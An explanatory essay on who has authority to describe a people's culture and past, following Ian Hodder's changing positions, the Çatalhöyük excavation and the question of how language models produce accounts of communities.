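# Community authority over accounts of culture and history: from archaeology to language models

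## Who decides how a people's past is described?

Archaeology is the study of past human life through the physical things people left behind, such as tools, pottery, buildings and graves. Archaeologists use those remains to build an account, meaning any description or explanation of a people's culture or past. Elders also give accounts, and for the last few years language models, the programs behind chatbots, have generated them on request. An account's affected community is the people whose culture or past it describes. An outside interpreter is a person, institution or system that gives an account of a community it does not belong to.

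Where one people colonised another, outsiders wrote most of the accounts of the colonised people's past in museums and textbooks. Since the 1980s some archaeologists, the best known being Ian Hodder of Cambridge, have argued that outsiders should help other peoples construct their own accounts. This proposal grew out of a debate over how much of any account comes from the excavated evidence and how much the archaeologist adds.

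### From objects to an account

In the nineteenth century the geologist William Buckland found a skeleton covered in red ochre in Paviland Cave in Wales, with worked ivory buried beside it. Chapman and Wylie (2016), in *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, trace the stories told about it. In the first, the dead person was an exciseman murdered by smugglers. Buckland then concluded from the ivory that the bones were a woman's, and different tellers made the "Red Lady of Paviland" a witch, a high-born Welsh ancestor, or a camp follower of the Roman army. By 1913 researchers had established that the skeleton was a man's, and in the 1960s they dated it to the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, about 26,000 years ago.

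All of this came from one burial. In the meantime, geologists had worked out how layers build up in caves, and scientists had developed ways to estimate the age of bone. Chapman and Wylie call such supporting knowledge "scaffolding", and they include institutions and social networks in it. Archaeologists need scaffolding to treat a bone as evidence of anything in particular. It at least lets them rule out some accounts, such as the claim that the man in the cave followed a Roman legion.

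In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes arranged archaeological inferences on a ladder from easiest to hardest. He thought it was fairly easy to work out how people made an object or fed themselves, a good deal harder to work out their social and political institutions, and hardest of all to work out their religion. Many archaeologists took this as advice to keep to the easier questions.

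### The processual programme and its critics

The American archaeologist Lewis Binford thought the advice was defeatist. In *Archaeology as Anthropology* (1962), he complained that his colleagues had described a great deal but explained almost nothing. He proposed to treat a culture as a system through which people adapt to their surroundings, and to look for the processes that change it. This approach became known as processual archaeology because of its focus on those processes, though at the time people mostly called it the "new" archaeology.

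His worked example was a puzzle from eastern North America, where people of the Archaic period made fine copper tools but their successors used copper mainly for things with no practical use, as if technology had gone backwards. Binford pointed out that the copper tools took enormous labour and long journeys to the source, so they were inefficient as tools and made better sense as signs of status. Once the population had grown too large for everyone to know everyone else, people needed a visible way to show who was who. Binford had used pieces of metal to draw a conclusion about social rank, which is well up Hawkes's ladder.

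A clever story about the past might be wrong, so in *An Archaeological Perspective* Binford proposes testing it. His example is African rock art. Similar paintings and engravings occur in the Sahara and in southern Africa, with almost nothing in between. Two separate traditions may have developed alike, or the people in the middle may have painted on wood that rotted. Arguing about vanished paintings can't settle the question, so Binford would derive a prediction about other objects. If the traditions were separate, then bead shapes, decorated bone and projectile points should show the same break. If they do, the missing paintings no longer matter. Binford contrasted this approach with the older habit of trusting an interpretation because its author was competent and honest.

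If tests decide which account of a people's past is right, the archaeologist's identity doesn't matter. An outsider's well-tested account is then better than an insider's untested one, whether or not the outsider had permission to give it.

Post-processual archaeology, a movement that began around 1980, holds that interpretations of the past depend on the interpreter's assumptions and social position. In *Archaeology in 1984*, Hodder (1984) argued for this using one of his own tests, which had seemed successful. Archaeologists had long assumed that British stone axes of the Neolithic, the first farming period, travelled by exchange from one person to the next. If so, people would have used and resharpened them along the way, and axes found far from the quarry should be smaller. Hodder found that they were. He then noticed that the same pattern would appear if everyone had walked to the quarry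 in person, because those who lived far away would go less often and make each axe last longer. The result therefore did not test whether the axes had been exchanged.

Hodder thought that archaeologists normally test theories against other theories that they have agreed not to question. Suppose an archaeologist expects a site to have belonged to hunter-gatherers, and the dig turns up cattle bones and cereal grains. These finds refute the theory only if archaeologists accept a particular definition of "domesticated" and assume that the layer holds the remains of a single economy and that the inhabitants raised the cattle instead of trading for them.

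The evidence from the axes does not fully support that conclusion. It shows that one prediction failed to distinguish between two explanations, which is a reason to look for a better prediction. Hodder expected this objection and replied that exchange itself remains unobservable, however ingenious the test. But the life of the man at Paviland is also unobservable, and some accounts of him have still been permanently ruled out.

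The chapter *Positivism and the 'new archaeology'* raises a deeper objection, borrowing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what there is to raising an arm besides the arm's upward movement. A boulder only moves, but a person raising an arm may be voting or calling for help, and measuring the movement will miss this. On this argument, social life gets its form from how its members understand it. If so, someone who grew up inside a practice may know something about it that no measurement supplies. The argument is strong for a living ceremony but much weaker for Neolithic axes, because none of their users are left to ask and a descendant five thousand years later may also be guessing.

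Chapman and Wylie write that the "theory wars" between the two camps have died down over the last two decades, though the underlying issues remain unsettled. They also note that even the fiercest critics of objectivity accepted that evidence can count against a theory. Most of what follows assumes only this middle position, that evidence limits what an interpreter can reasonably claim but still leaves a lot of room for different interpretations.

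### Why outsiders did the describing

Eastern North America has tens of thousands of earthen mounds, the largest of which, at Cahokia in Illinois, is about 100 feet high. *Mound Builders, Mound Blunders* (Perkins, 2025) recounts how American settlers explained them. The settlers believed that Indigenous people were incapable of such engineering, so they credited a vanished race, variously identified as Canaanites, Vikings or giants. The English astronomer Francis Baily, who helped dig into mounds in Ohio in the 1790s, was sure that the builders were "more enlightened than the present Indians", partly because he believed that the present Indians had no tradition about the mounds.

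The belief that the Indians had driven out an older and better people was convenient, because it made taking their land seem only to continue a pattern. The missionary John Heckewelder consulted Lenape people but gave them no say in how he used their testimony. They told him of a tall people called the Alligewi, and he used this as support for a lost race of giants.

In 1894 Cyrus Thomas of the Bureau of American Ethnology, a federal research office, published the report that ended the lost race theory's standing as serious science. His teams had excavated hundreds of sites and collected more than 40,000 objects. Perkins warns against reading this as science defeating myth, because careful excavators had been at work throughout the century and many of them had supported the myth. Outsiders made the error, but outsiders also corrected it, and their correction was right. This complicates the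 case for community authority, which has to account for Thomas as well as Baily.

The people who interpreted the past were nearly always outsiders, largely because outsiders held the power. The governments that took the land also paid for the surveys and the museums, and descendants had no legal means of stopping collectors from opening graves. *Reconciling American archaeology & Native America* describes a "silent taking of graves" in the name of nation and science. Theory also supported this arrangement. In *Alternative Archaeologies*, the Canadian archaeologist Bruce Trigger argued that a country's place in the world shapes the questions its archaeologists ask and the answers they find reasonable. *Archaeology and the Politics of Theory* summarises him as saying that colonial archaeologies reduced non-Western societies to static living museums. If a people has supposedly never changed,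 it has no history of its own to tell, and an outsider can study it as an example of everyone's past.

Better methods alone did not fix this. *How can archaeology help shape decolonial futures* reports that Flinders Petrie, often called the father of scientific method in Egyptian archaeology, used his work in Egypt to support eugenics and supplied human bones for eugenics research. Trigger (1980), in *Archaeology and the Image of the American Indian*, found that the new archaeology, though rigorous, still treated Native peoples as objects of research. *Who Writes about Archaeology?* (Heath-Stout, 2020) reports that counts of journal authors since the 1980s have shown a homogeneous group, although most of those counts looked only at gender.

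### Voice, decision right and right to withhold

People who agree that communities should have "a say" often want different things. An imaginary museum display illustrates the differences. A city museum owns a carved mask that a collector took from a coastal people a century ago. It hangs in a glass case above a label where the curators have written that dancers wore it in healing ceremonies.

The museum might invite the community to write a second panel and hang it beside the first. In it, the elders explain that the mask has nothing to do with healing and that it belongs to one family. The curators read this, disagree, and leave their own label in place, so visitors must decide for themselves between the two accounts. The community now has a voice, meaning that it can state its own account but has no power over what others say.

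The museum might instead agree to show no label until the community's council has approved it. The council could then strike out the healing ceremonies and refuse permission to print the mask on tea towels. This is a decision right, the power to approve, change or refuse an account or a use of the community's heritage. It is much stronger than a voice, but unlike a voice, it can prevent visitors from hearing about the healing ceremonies even if the curators had good evidence for them.

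Suppose a song goes with the mask, and only initiated members of the family may know it. A collector wrote down the words, which are now in the museum's catalogue. The community wants the words removed from the catalogue and kept out of circulation, not translated better or labelled more respectfully. The power to insist on this is a right to withhold. It covers the knowledge itself, no matter who wants to repeat it or how accurately they would do so.

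A community could reasonably want all three for the same mask, but they conflict. A right to withhold works only while there is no audience, which a voice needs. The right to withhold is also the hardest of the three to restore after a breach, since a museum can replace a bad label but cannot make its readers forget a song it has disclosed.

### How a language model comes to describe a people

A language model's answers about a people come from a process with several stages, and outsiders' work can enter at every stage. The model doesn't keep a separate file on each people that someone could correct.

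Developers train a language model on a vast collection of text, much of it from websites and books. The model computes how likely each possible next fragment of a word is, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent text on almost any subject. The training text includes many works by outsiders, such as excavation reports, missionaries' memoirs, museum catalogues and encyclopaedia articles. Nineteenth-century books about a supposed lost race of mound builders are out of copyright and easy to find online, as are many books that refute them. What a community has passed on by word of mouth is absent unless somebody wrote it down, and that person was often an outsider like the missionary John Heckewelder.

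The next stage is training on preferred answers. People, or another model following written guidelines, compare several answers to the same question and mark the best one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. At this stage the outsiders contribute sample answers, guidelines and judgements. A rater who has never met a Lenape person can tell whether an answer about the Lenape is clear and polite, but may not know whether a Lenape person would recognise the description.

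When a question arrives, many systems also search the web or a chosen collection of documents and give the model the question together with the passages ranked most relevant. Outsiders' texts enter again through this search, and a large museum's page may well outrank a small tribal office's. But the search can also supply a community's own page soon after the community publishes it, without anyone retraining the model.

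Lastly, the developer, or a business that builds on the developer's model, writes instructions that accompany every conversation. They set the tone, rule out some topics and specify when the model should cite its sources. Because they are usually short and general, the same instruction can affect how the model describes any people's past. An instruction to present both sides of a dispute, for example, also determines how the model treats a disagreement between an elder and an excavator.

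Researchers have found many errors in what models generate about Indigenous peoples. The problem of authority would remain even if models made no errors, because an accurate answer could still contain the words of the song.

The museum's curators had written one label for one mask, so they could send the council a draft and wait for a reply before opening the exhibition. A scholar can do much the same with a manuscript. A language model composes a new answer in seconds for each person who asks, and the next person may get different wording or a different claim. A council therefore has no draft to read beforehand, and no single council could speak for all the peoples that users ask about. Hodder and those who followed him had scholars in mind, and it is an open question whether a rule meant for scholars can govern a system that answers anyone about any people.

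## What did Ian Hodder argue about interpreting other people's pasts?

Hodder is usually credited with the position that archaeologists have no right to interpret the prehistory of ethnic or cultural groups other than their own, and should simply give members of those groups the means to construct their own views of the past. One widely read online summary of post-processual archaeology attributes this position to him and cites only *Archaeology in 1984*.

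Hodder never writes in that article that an archaeologist lacks the right to interpret anyone's past. The words "no right" appear in a passage he quotes from the magazine *Treasure Hunting*, whose writer complained that professionals treated amateurs with metal detectors as having no right to an interest in British history. Hodder's worry in the article is that professionals were shutting other people out.

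The stricter wording may come from Trigger. The online summary's next sentence, on the founding of the World Archaeological Congress in 1986, cites his *A History of Archaeological Thought* (first published in 1989). An editor working from that book could have carried over Trigger's paraphrase and cited Hodder's article for it. This is a guess based on weak evidence, the position of a footnote, but it would fit Trigger's own views. In a chapter of *Evaluating Multiple Narratives* (Habu, Fawcett and Matsunaga, 2008), he opposes giving any group an exclusive right to control the interpretation of its own past, and people often describe a view they oppose in stronger terms than its holders use.

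The strict rule would have barred Cyrus Thomas from publishing his report on the mounds of eastern North America, even though he was right about who built them. What Hodder actually wrote would allow the report but also give Native accounts of the mounds a place in the same debate.

### The argument of 1984

Hodder knew the methods he was attacking. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he spent the early 1970s at Cambridge on a doctorate in spatial analysis, the study of patterns in where objects are found. He and a colleague ran the test on Neolithic stone axes themselves, and a few invented numbers help show what went wrong with it.

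Suppose that a new axe is 20 centimetres long. In the first story, people trade axes from hand to hand. Each owner lives 20 kilometres further from the quarry than the last and grinds away a centimetre in resharpening. An axe discarded 100 kilometres away has had five owners and measures 15 centimetres. In the second story, nobody trades. Every family walks to the quarry for its axes, and a year's use grinds away half a centimetre. A family 20 kilometres away replaces its axe every two years, when it is down to 19 centimetres, while a family 100 kilometres away replaces its axe every ten years, when it is down to 15. In both stories, discarded axes are one centimetre shorter for every 20 kilometres from the quarry, so their average length at each distance can't show which story is true.

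Archaeologists might be able to tell whether families fetched their own axes or traded for them by looking for long axes far from the quarry. A family 100 kilometres away that fetched its own axe would have a nearly new one for a while after each trip and would occasionally lose it, so a few long axes should turn up there. If axes arrived only after four other people had worn them down, no long ones should turn up. But this test assumes that people used every axe before trading it away, and they might have kept some unused as gifts. An archaeologist would then have to look for traces of wear, which requires a further assumption about what wear looks like.

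Hodder had this regress in mind when he argued that archaeologists test theories against other theories and never against bare data. He thought that even counting depends on theory. Some archaeologists had proposed that where husbands move in with their wives' families, distinct styles of pottery will cluster in different parts of a settlement. Testing this requires sorting the broken pots into types. Sorting them by decoration may produce different clusters from sorting them by shape, and archaeologists can't tell from the pottery alone which to use.

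Hodder admitted that most disciplines face the same problem, but he thought it was particularly bad in archaeology because "so little is known and yet so much is said". The problem is therefore one of degree, and if it comes from a shortage of evidence, more evidence should reduce it, as better dating did for the skeleton at Paviland.

He nevertheless drew the sweeping conclusion that there is no external, objective basis for choosing between two accounts that start from different assumptions if both are well argued, internally coherent and consistent with the data. These conditions would exclude the story of a vanished race of mound builders, which had real excavations behind it but no longer fitted the finds once Thomas's teams had reported. However, Hodder weakened his conditions by putting "fitting" in quotation marks and arguing that archaeologists formulate their data as part of the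 same argument as their theories. If they do, a determined theorist can make almost any account fit the data.

Hodder argued that when the evidence fits several accounts of the past, social interests explain why one of them ends up in the textbooks. He pointed to STOP, a campaign against treasure hunting backed by most of Britain's main archaeological bodies. The campaigners claimed in a pamphlet that everyone needs the stability that comes from knowing their own heritage. A small pilot survey in Cambridge suggested that they had mistaken the outlook of some social groups for a universal need. People with a higher education tended to think that people need a distant past, while those in unskilled jobs who had left school early were more likely to call archaeology a complete waste of money.

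The survey is weak support for the larger claim, because it measured how much people valued archaeology, not whether archaeologists' accounts were slanted. Hodder argued more convincingly that the new archaeology described every past society in terms of its technical control over nature, and so made the priorities of the modern industrial West look like laws of human life. It treated ancient Egypt and the hunter-gatherers of Scandinavia as mere examples of general processes. He also thought that a profession that presents one view of the past as the correct one exercises a hidden form of social control. The article opens with the Party slogan from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that whoever controls the past controls the future.

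Hodder's remedy was for other groups to write their own pasts. He listed other social groups in England, women in England and America, ethnic minorities, and archaeologists in less-developed countries. The list does not name Indigenous peoples as such, and many of the people on it lived in the same countries as the professionals who had overlooked them. Hodder wrote that these groups "should be encouraged to develop their own observational, methodological and historical theories". In one respect this goes further than the popular summary. A group with its own observational theories would decide for itself what to look for and what counts as finding it, whereas equipping a group could mean only teaching its members to dig and date as Cambridge archaeologists do.

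Hodder then wanted people to discuss the different viewpoints openly, and he hoped the discussion would help to change society. He offered these groups a voice, but nowhere in the article did he give them the right to decide what anyone else publishes. His enthusiasm for open debate is also hard to reconcile with a right to withhold information.

### Why the strict rule does not follow

Near the end of the article, Hodder writes that "the past is everybody's past", which seems to conflict with his wish, a few lines earlier, for groups to write "their own pasts". If the Lenape past is everybody's, then a Lenape historian and a Cambridge lecturer may both write about it. The two phrases are compatible if a group owns the account it writes but nobody owns the events the account describes. Hodder did not say this explicitly, and a reader who remembers only the earlier phrase could easily think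 he supported something like the strict rule.

The premises don't justify a ban on outside interpretation either, unless another premise is added. If there is no neutral ground for ranking coherent accounts, nobody can rank the insider's account above the outsider's, or the reverse. The argument therefore removes the professional's special authority without giving it to anyone else.

They could add that a past belongs to the descendants of the people who lived it, but "everybody's past" already suggests otherwise, and Hodder later rejected the idea outright. They could also add that people understand their own practices so well that their accounts are authoritative, but Hodder had evidence that complicates this. He once asked British punks why they used safety pins. As he and Scott Hutson recall in *Post-processual archaeology*, a chapter of the textbook *Reading the Past* (Hodder and Hutson,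 2003), the punks seemed to make up their reasons as they talked, contradicting themselves and changing their answers as a social tactic. He concluded that none of the reasons was correct or incorrect. The punks surely knew things about safety pins that he didn't, but being punks didn't give them a single authoritative account.

A more promising argument against outside interpretation is that outsiders have most of the journals, museums and money, so their accounts can drown out everyone else's even in a debate that is open to all. This is a serious reason for outsiders to share their funds or keep quiet for a while. But it does not show that they have no right to interpret, and it would weaken as the imbalance shrank. A ban could also hurt the people it aims to protect. Hodder and Hutson point out that Aboriginal people in Australia and Inuit in Canada have used archaeological interpretations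 in their land claims. Without the work of outside archaeologists, they would have had less evidence to take to court.

Hodder was unsure what his proposal meant for Western professionals like himself, though he did not suggest that they stop work. Other groups might appropriate the past for their own purposes, leaving these professionals to serve a shrinking public. Or the professionals might retrain and come to see the past as an arena in which different values compete.

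### Guarded objectivity

In 1984 Hodder accepted the word "relativism" for his position but denied that it led to anarchy. He wrote that archaeology can neither provide objective truth nor approach it. His position had changed by 1991, when he set his approach apart from postmodern and poststructuralist ones in *Interpretive Archaeology and Its Role*. Those approaches stress that meanings are unstable and that readers can always find new meanings. Hodder now wanted archaeologists to accept "a guarded objectivity of the data". He combined this with hermeneutic procedures, which are methods for working out what things meant to the people who used them, and reflexivity, the habit of examining how one's own assumptions affect the result.

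A hermeneutic procedure goes back and forth between a single find and its surroundings. An archaeologist who finds a pot in a woman's grave might guess that pots stood for women. She then checks other graves, houses and rubbish heaps, and if she finds a similar pot buried with a man, she has to revise the guess. Another archaeologist might have started with a different guess, but the evidence that made her revise hers exists independently of her, which is roughly what guarded objectivity requires.

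Hodder's reasons for the change were clearer by 2003, when he and Hutson rejected the view that "anything goes". If everyone's interpretation is equally good, they argued, archaeologists cannot appeal to the evidence when a fascist dictatorship misuses the past, and the version with the most power behind it will spread. In 1984 Hodder had seen the threat of Orwell's world in a profession that claimed objective knowledge, and now he also saw it in one that had given up on evidence.

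Hodder and Hutson also write that an interpretation may be biased and still be right. An archaeologist who works for one side in a land claim has an interest in the result, but the old village may still be where she says it is. Showing that an account serves somebody's interest is therefore a reason to check it, but doesn't prove it wrong. The 1984 article relied heavily on appeals to interests, which this concession makes much weaker.

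They still rejected the older belief in neutral tests, maintaining in the same chapter that "method too is ideological". If every method carries its own politics, it is hard to see how a scholar can rule out a bad account. They answer that people can hold more than one viewpoint in mind and examine each in the light of the others. This is a sensible description of good judgement, but it gives no procedure for reaching a verdict when two sensible people disagree.

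Hodder's arguments are more convincing when applied to a case. In 1991 a firm working for the US government began excavating a planned office site in Manhattan, where old maps showed an African cemetery. In less than a year its workers had removed more than 400 burials, and the study of the bones concentrated on classifying them by race. A coalition of residents, clergy, artists and politicians stopped the dig. The remains went to a team of African-American anthropologists whose research plan had the descendant community's support. In his chapter of the Habu volume, Hodder adds that the team had shown a draft of the plan to African Americans and others with an interest in the site and asked for criticism and new questions.

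The new team used methods including molecular genetics and the chemical analysis of bone, and found signs of malnutrition and extreme physical strain. These findings made it harder to believe that slavery had been mainly Southern. The descendants influenced who would study the dead and which questions the researchers would address, but they did not dictate the findings. Hodder and Hutson think it helped that the archaeologists and the community were both African American, but they cite work with Native Americans to argue that a collaboration can succeed without shared ethnicity. The strict rule would have limited the outsiders in those collaborations to providing equipment.

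### From many voices to a right to take part

According to Habu and colleagues, Hodder was arguing by 1999 that archaeologists have a moral responsibility to help many groups take part in interpreting a site. He called this multivocality, the practice of presenting several groups' interpretations of one site or past together. He made it part of his excavation at Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic settlement in Turkey.

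He soon saw dangers in the idea. In his chapter for Habu and colleagues, he warns that letting marginal groups speak achieves little unless others also hear and answer them. He also warns that the local "is not always right". Groups that were once marginal are as capable of nationalism as any others, and outsiders may have to step in to prevent one group from destroying another's heritage. He adds that professional archaeologists have a duty to contest interpretations that contradict the material data, which implies that they have some right to interpret other people's pasts.

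In the same chapter, Hodder imagines the interested parties sitting around a table. He asks whether they should all have an equal voice, or whether those who suffered most under colonial rule or those who paid for the work should have more say. He gives no general answer. He doubts that anyone can define a universal right to heritage, because claims to it always involve saying "this is mine and not yours" to some extent. He prefers to ask whether a particular claim advances basic human rights, such as liberty and economic welfare.

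Two years later, Hodder's *Cultural Heritage Rights* (2010) did propose a right of a different kind. It rejected any right based on descent, arguing that archaeology, history and anthropology cannot support one. In remarks quoted in the online essay *against cultural property*, he explains that cultures mix and keep changing, which makes it difficult to link a past culture to a present people. The number of ancestors adds to the difficulty. Twenty generations back, a family tree has places for more than a million ancestors, though many people fill several of those places. The Neolithic is about two hundred generations back. An enormous number of living people are probably descended from the people of a Neolithic village, and most of them don't know it.

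Hodder's objection to claims based on descent works much less well when a community wants back something that a collector took a century ago. A family that wants its carved mask back from a museum may know the name of the great-grandfather who danced in it. Many communities also base their claims on grounds that his objection doesn't address, such as a treaty, a government that has never stopped meeting, or a well-documented theft.

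Hodder replaces descent with capability, an idea he took from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They compare people's well-being by what each person is able to do, rather than by how much they own or how satisfied they feel. A villager may have a legal right to visit a temple, but she can't make much use of it if entry costs a week's wages and all the signs are in a foreign language. Hodder concludes that everyone has a right to take part in, and benefit from, heritage that matters to their well-being. His examples of taking part include education, performance, religious experience and employment. Everyone also has duties towards other people who need the same monument, and he stresses that these duties are owed to those people rather than to the monument itself.

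On this view, the family would have a strong claim to the mask because its members cannot hold their ceremony without it. But the claim would not rest on their ancestry, and a school class or a scholar of carving would have a claim too. Somebody would have to weigh these claims. The family would probably win, since a class can learn a good deal from a replica and the dancers may be unable to use one.

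The secret song that goes with the mask is a harder case, because a right for everyone to take part fits badly with a right to withhold, which keeps nearly everyone out. The family could reply that the song works only while it is secret, so publishing the words would take away something the family can do and give strangers very little. That is a good reply, but the family would still have to justify its secret to whoever weighs the loss against the gain, whereas a right based on descent would have protected the song without any discussion.

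It is also unclear who would be competent to weigh competing claims. *Cultural Heritage Rights* concedes that few archaeologists or heritage managers are trained to assess the economic and social benefits of a site. A right for everyone may also favour those who already have the means to press it. A hotel developer can commission a report on how a ruin will improve the region's well-being, and the small community that lost the land becomes one claimant among several. A defender of capability could answer that the people who are able to do least should come first. Hodder could give the same answer, which would settle his question about who should have the louder voice in favour of those who lost the most.

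Hodder continued to complain about dominant groups through all these changes. An archaeologist's blog post, *Ian Hodder says archaeology is bullshit. My reply* (2018), quotes his objection that archaeologists often make the past serve the "contemporary preoccupations of dominant groups". Hodder wrote that he had become tired of archaeologists who just mirror present concerns. The blogger replied that archaeologists excavate, analyse and date things to learn about the past. Hodder must at least partly agree, because blaming archaeologists for mirroring the present only makes sense if they could do something else.

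### Three versions of the position

People who cite Hodder may mean any of three positions. The strong version is the popular summary, the moderate version combines his 1984 proposal with his guarded objectivity of 1991, and the late version is from 2010.

- Strong version: outsiders have no right to interpret another people's past and should only equip that people to interpret it.
- Moderate version: every group should have the means to develop its own account of the past, and all accounts, including those of outsiders, remain open to debate and to correction by evidence.
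- Late version: everyone, whatever their ancestry, has a right to take part in heritage that matters to their well-being, and has duties to others who need the same heritage.

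## What happened when Hodder's own excavation invited other voices?

In 1993 Hodder reopened the excavation at Çatalhöyük in central Turkey and used it to try out the moderate version of his position. Over the next 25 years villagers, pilgrims, artists, sponsors and politicians offered their own accounts of the site, some of them in the project's visitor centre. But the archaeologists, the companies that paid for the work and the Turkish state still made nearly all the important decisions.

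The settlement is a mound 21 metres high that covers 13 hectares of the Konya plain. People lived there from about 7400 to 6200 BCE and buried their dead beneath the floors of their houses. The British archaeologist James Mellaart excavated it in the 1960s and made it famous for its wall paintings, plaster reliefs and female figurines. He thought its people had worshipped a Mother Goddess.

Çatalhöyük is an awkward test of community authority because the people who lived there passed out of living memory thousands of years ago. The people of Küçükköy, the village a kilometre away, don't regard themselves as their descendants, and migrants from the Balkans settled many of the villages nearby. The excavation can therefore show how much interpretation archaeologists will share when they choose to, but it is much less useful for working out what they owe to descendants.

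### Interpretation at the trowel's edge

Archaeologists often invite other views only at the end, for a museum display. Some of the Goddess groups who visited Çatalhöyük because of Mellaart's theory told Hodder that this was too late because "the data are already interpreted by you", as he recalls in *Developing a Reflexive Method in Archaeology* (2000).

Hodder thought they were right. Suppose a team plans to excavate a tenth of the pits on a site and a fifth of the hearths. The digger has to decide whether a dark patch is a pit or a hearth before digging it, so she is interpreting before she has any data. Hodder responded with what he called a reflexive method, a set of working habits meant to make archaeologists notice and record their assumptions as they dig.

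Every day or two, the specialists in bones, seeds and pottery left their laboratories to tour the trenches and discuss with the diggers which layers to study most closely. They analysed some finds quickly so that diggers could learn the date of the pottery in a layer while they were still digging that layer. Hodder called this "interpretation at the trowel's edge".

The diggers also kept diaries in the project's database and explained their work on video. Anyone who looked up layer 321 could find a list of its animal bones, the digger's diary entry about it, and a clip of her pointing at it. If she had assumed from the start that the room was a shrine, a sceptic could take that into account.

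Hodder planned to put the whole database online. He admitted that rivals might publish the data before the project's younger members could, but thought such concerns could not justify keeping archaeological information secret for long. This did not harm the villagers, who had no secrets in the database, but the same policy would seriously harm the family whose sacred song is in a museum catalogue.

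Anthropologists lived on the site and studied the archaeologists. One looked for assumptions the team had not noticed, another examined how it drew and photographed the site, and a third studied the team's effect on the village. The British Institute at Ankara's *Çatalhöyük Village Ethnoarchaeology Project* (2022) describes an early version of this work, begun in the mid-1990s, as "an anthropology of archaeology".

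The team found these habits hard to keep up. According to Hodder, they worked best in 1999, when 20 professionals dug for six months without students to train. In July 2003 the anthropologist Kathryn Rountree spent three and a half weeks at the site and found that nobody had written in the shared diary that season or the season before. The team had grown to about 80 people, from well-known professors to undergraduates on their first dig. Two junior members told her they were "still apprentices", which she took to mean that they didn't feel entitled to share their ideas. Others kept their data to themselves because their careers depended on publishing it first. A labourer from the village was probably even less likely than a student on the team to offer an interpretation.

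The tours, videos and database lasted better than the diaries. In *Revisiting reflexive archaeology at Çatalhöyük* (2015), Berggren, Dell'Unto and colleagues, including Hodder, describe how the team continued the method with digital and 3D recording. They stress that digital data can break down barriers between specialists. That is useful, but it leaves out the villagers, who were not specialists.

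### The Goddess visitors

Rountree had gone to Çatalhöyük partly to study its Goddess visitors. Many practised a modern Goddess religion or some form of Paganism, and for them the visit was a pilgrimage. Many were feminists, though some had simply loved Mellaart's work for decades. The visitors tended to believe that people at Çatalhöyük had pictured the divine chiefly as a great Goddess, and that men and women had lived there on more equal terms before patriarchy took over.

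The visitors' comments in the guest book were mostly joyful and grateful, but some were angry. One woman was outraged that the project had used an image usually taken to be the Mother Goddess as a unisex toilet sign. She also asked why the archaeologists treated projectile points as evidence of warfare rather than hunting. Several visitors told the archaeologists to separate opinion from fact and called the failure to do so poor science. Rountree found this ironic, since archaeologists usually see themselves as the scientific side in this argument.

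Hodder took these visitors seriously. He published a dialogue with one of them on the project's website, and the visitors' interest in the role of women helped prompt a study of ancient DNA. If families had passed houses down through the female line, the people buried under successive floors should include several generations of mothers and daughters. By 2002 the study had shown only that some ancient DNA might survive in the bones.

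In *Ethics and Archaeology* (2002), Hodder reports that chemical analysis of the bones and wear on the teeth showed no clear difference between the diets of men and women. Their graves were also alike, and the living had removed and kept the skulls of some men and women. This suggested a fair degree of equality, but not rule by women. Hodder also found no unambiguous image of a woman giving birth, suckling or looking after a child, so he doubted that the powerful women in the art were mothers. Some Goddess followers revised their views to fit the new evidence, while others walked out of his lectures.

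The Goddess groups influenced which questions the project asked but had no power over the answers. This seems right for a question such as whether women ate as well as men, because bones are better evidence than anyone's convictions. The meaning of an image is much harder to settle. Mellaart had identified a series of plaster wall reliefs as the Mother Goddess. In 2005 the team found a bear-shaped stamp seal with the same shape as some of the reliefs, and declared that the reliefs were bears too. Marler (2007) and a colleague argued, in a journal issue on the dispute that Marler edited, that the bear might itself be a goddess. The seal is good evidence that the reliefs show bears, but it is hard to think of a find that would show that a bear was not also a goddess.

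At Hodder's invitation, Rountree wrote two panels for the visitor centre that presented the site from the Goddess visitors' point of view and quoted extensively from the visitors' book. They were much like the second panel beside the mask in the imaginary museum. Rountree suspected that some of the visitors would see the panels as tokenism, because views included with the archaeologists' permission did not carry the same weight as the archaeologists' own.

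She had also studied Goddess visitors at the Neolithic temples of Malta. Archaeologists there were about as far from the Goddess view, but relations were calmer. She thought Hodder's openness explained the difference. He had promised a site of many voices, and well-read visitors who were used to debate expected him to keep that promise. In *Talking Past Each Other* (2007), she argues that such conversations sometimes stall because the two sides have different ideas of what counts as knowledge, though she describes one in 2005 that went relatively well.

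Many villagers disliked having strangers dance and chant on the mound, and the project sometimes stayed away from Goddess events to avoid offending them. Inviting both groups gave Hodder no way to settle disagreements between them, so the project had to decide whose wishes to follow.

### What the villagers were asked

The excavation employed up to 50 local people for a few months each year as labourers, guards, cooks and sorters of finds. The project also helped to bring the village a new well, a school and a library. Women from the village put together an exhibit for the visitor centre with help from the resident anthropologist, Ayfer Bartu. They chose to show the plants that grow on the mound, which they use as herbs and medicines, and left out the Neolithic.

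In 2001 the project paid a group of villagers to discuss the latest laboratory results. The villagers knew how ovens of different shapes and clays behave, and how the wind affects where to put a fireplace. They also asked why anyone had settled on that spot, which was a good question because the surrounding land had flooded every year and the nearest dry fields were at least ten kilometres away. Hodder suggested that the settlers may have wanted to be near the lime-rich clays they used to plaster their houses.

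Hodder valued this practical knowledge but denied that the villagers had any privileged insight into the Neolithic. He wrote that claiming they did would "museumize" them. His objection is fair and echoes Trigger's complaint about colonial archaeologists who treated living peoples as relics. His position also left the villagers advising on ovens while the archaeologists decided what the evidence meant.

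Sonya Atalay, an Ojibwe archaeologist who had worked at the site for ten years, writes in *Global Application of Indigenous Archaeology* (2007) that she sometimes felt like a colonizer there, studying and writing someone else's heritage. In 2006 she tried to start a community-based participatory research project, in which residents and researchers choose the questions, collect the data and interpret it together.

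Her plan failed within days because the people she approached in Küçükköy felt they knew far too little to take part. She and Burcu Tung, a Turkish-speaking doctoral student, instead carried out 25 interviews in four nearby villages and towns. Hodder's project had been running for 13 years by then, but labourers said they couldn't answer when neighbours kept asking what the dig had found. They could tell when the archaeologists were excited, but nobody told them why.

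Interviewees also raised worries that the archaeologists had done little to address. One person asked where the mass grave was, assuming the team reburied the skeletons it dug up. Others said the bones of the dead were "aching" from the disturbance. One worker had asked his imam whether the job was a sin, and the imam had told him it wasn't, because the people buried at Çatalhöyük were not Muslims.

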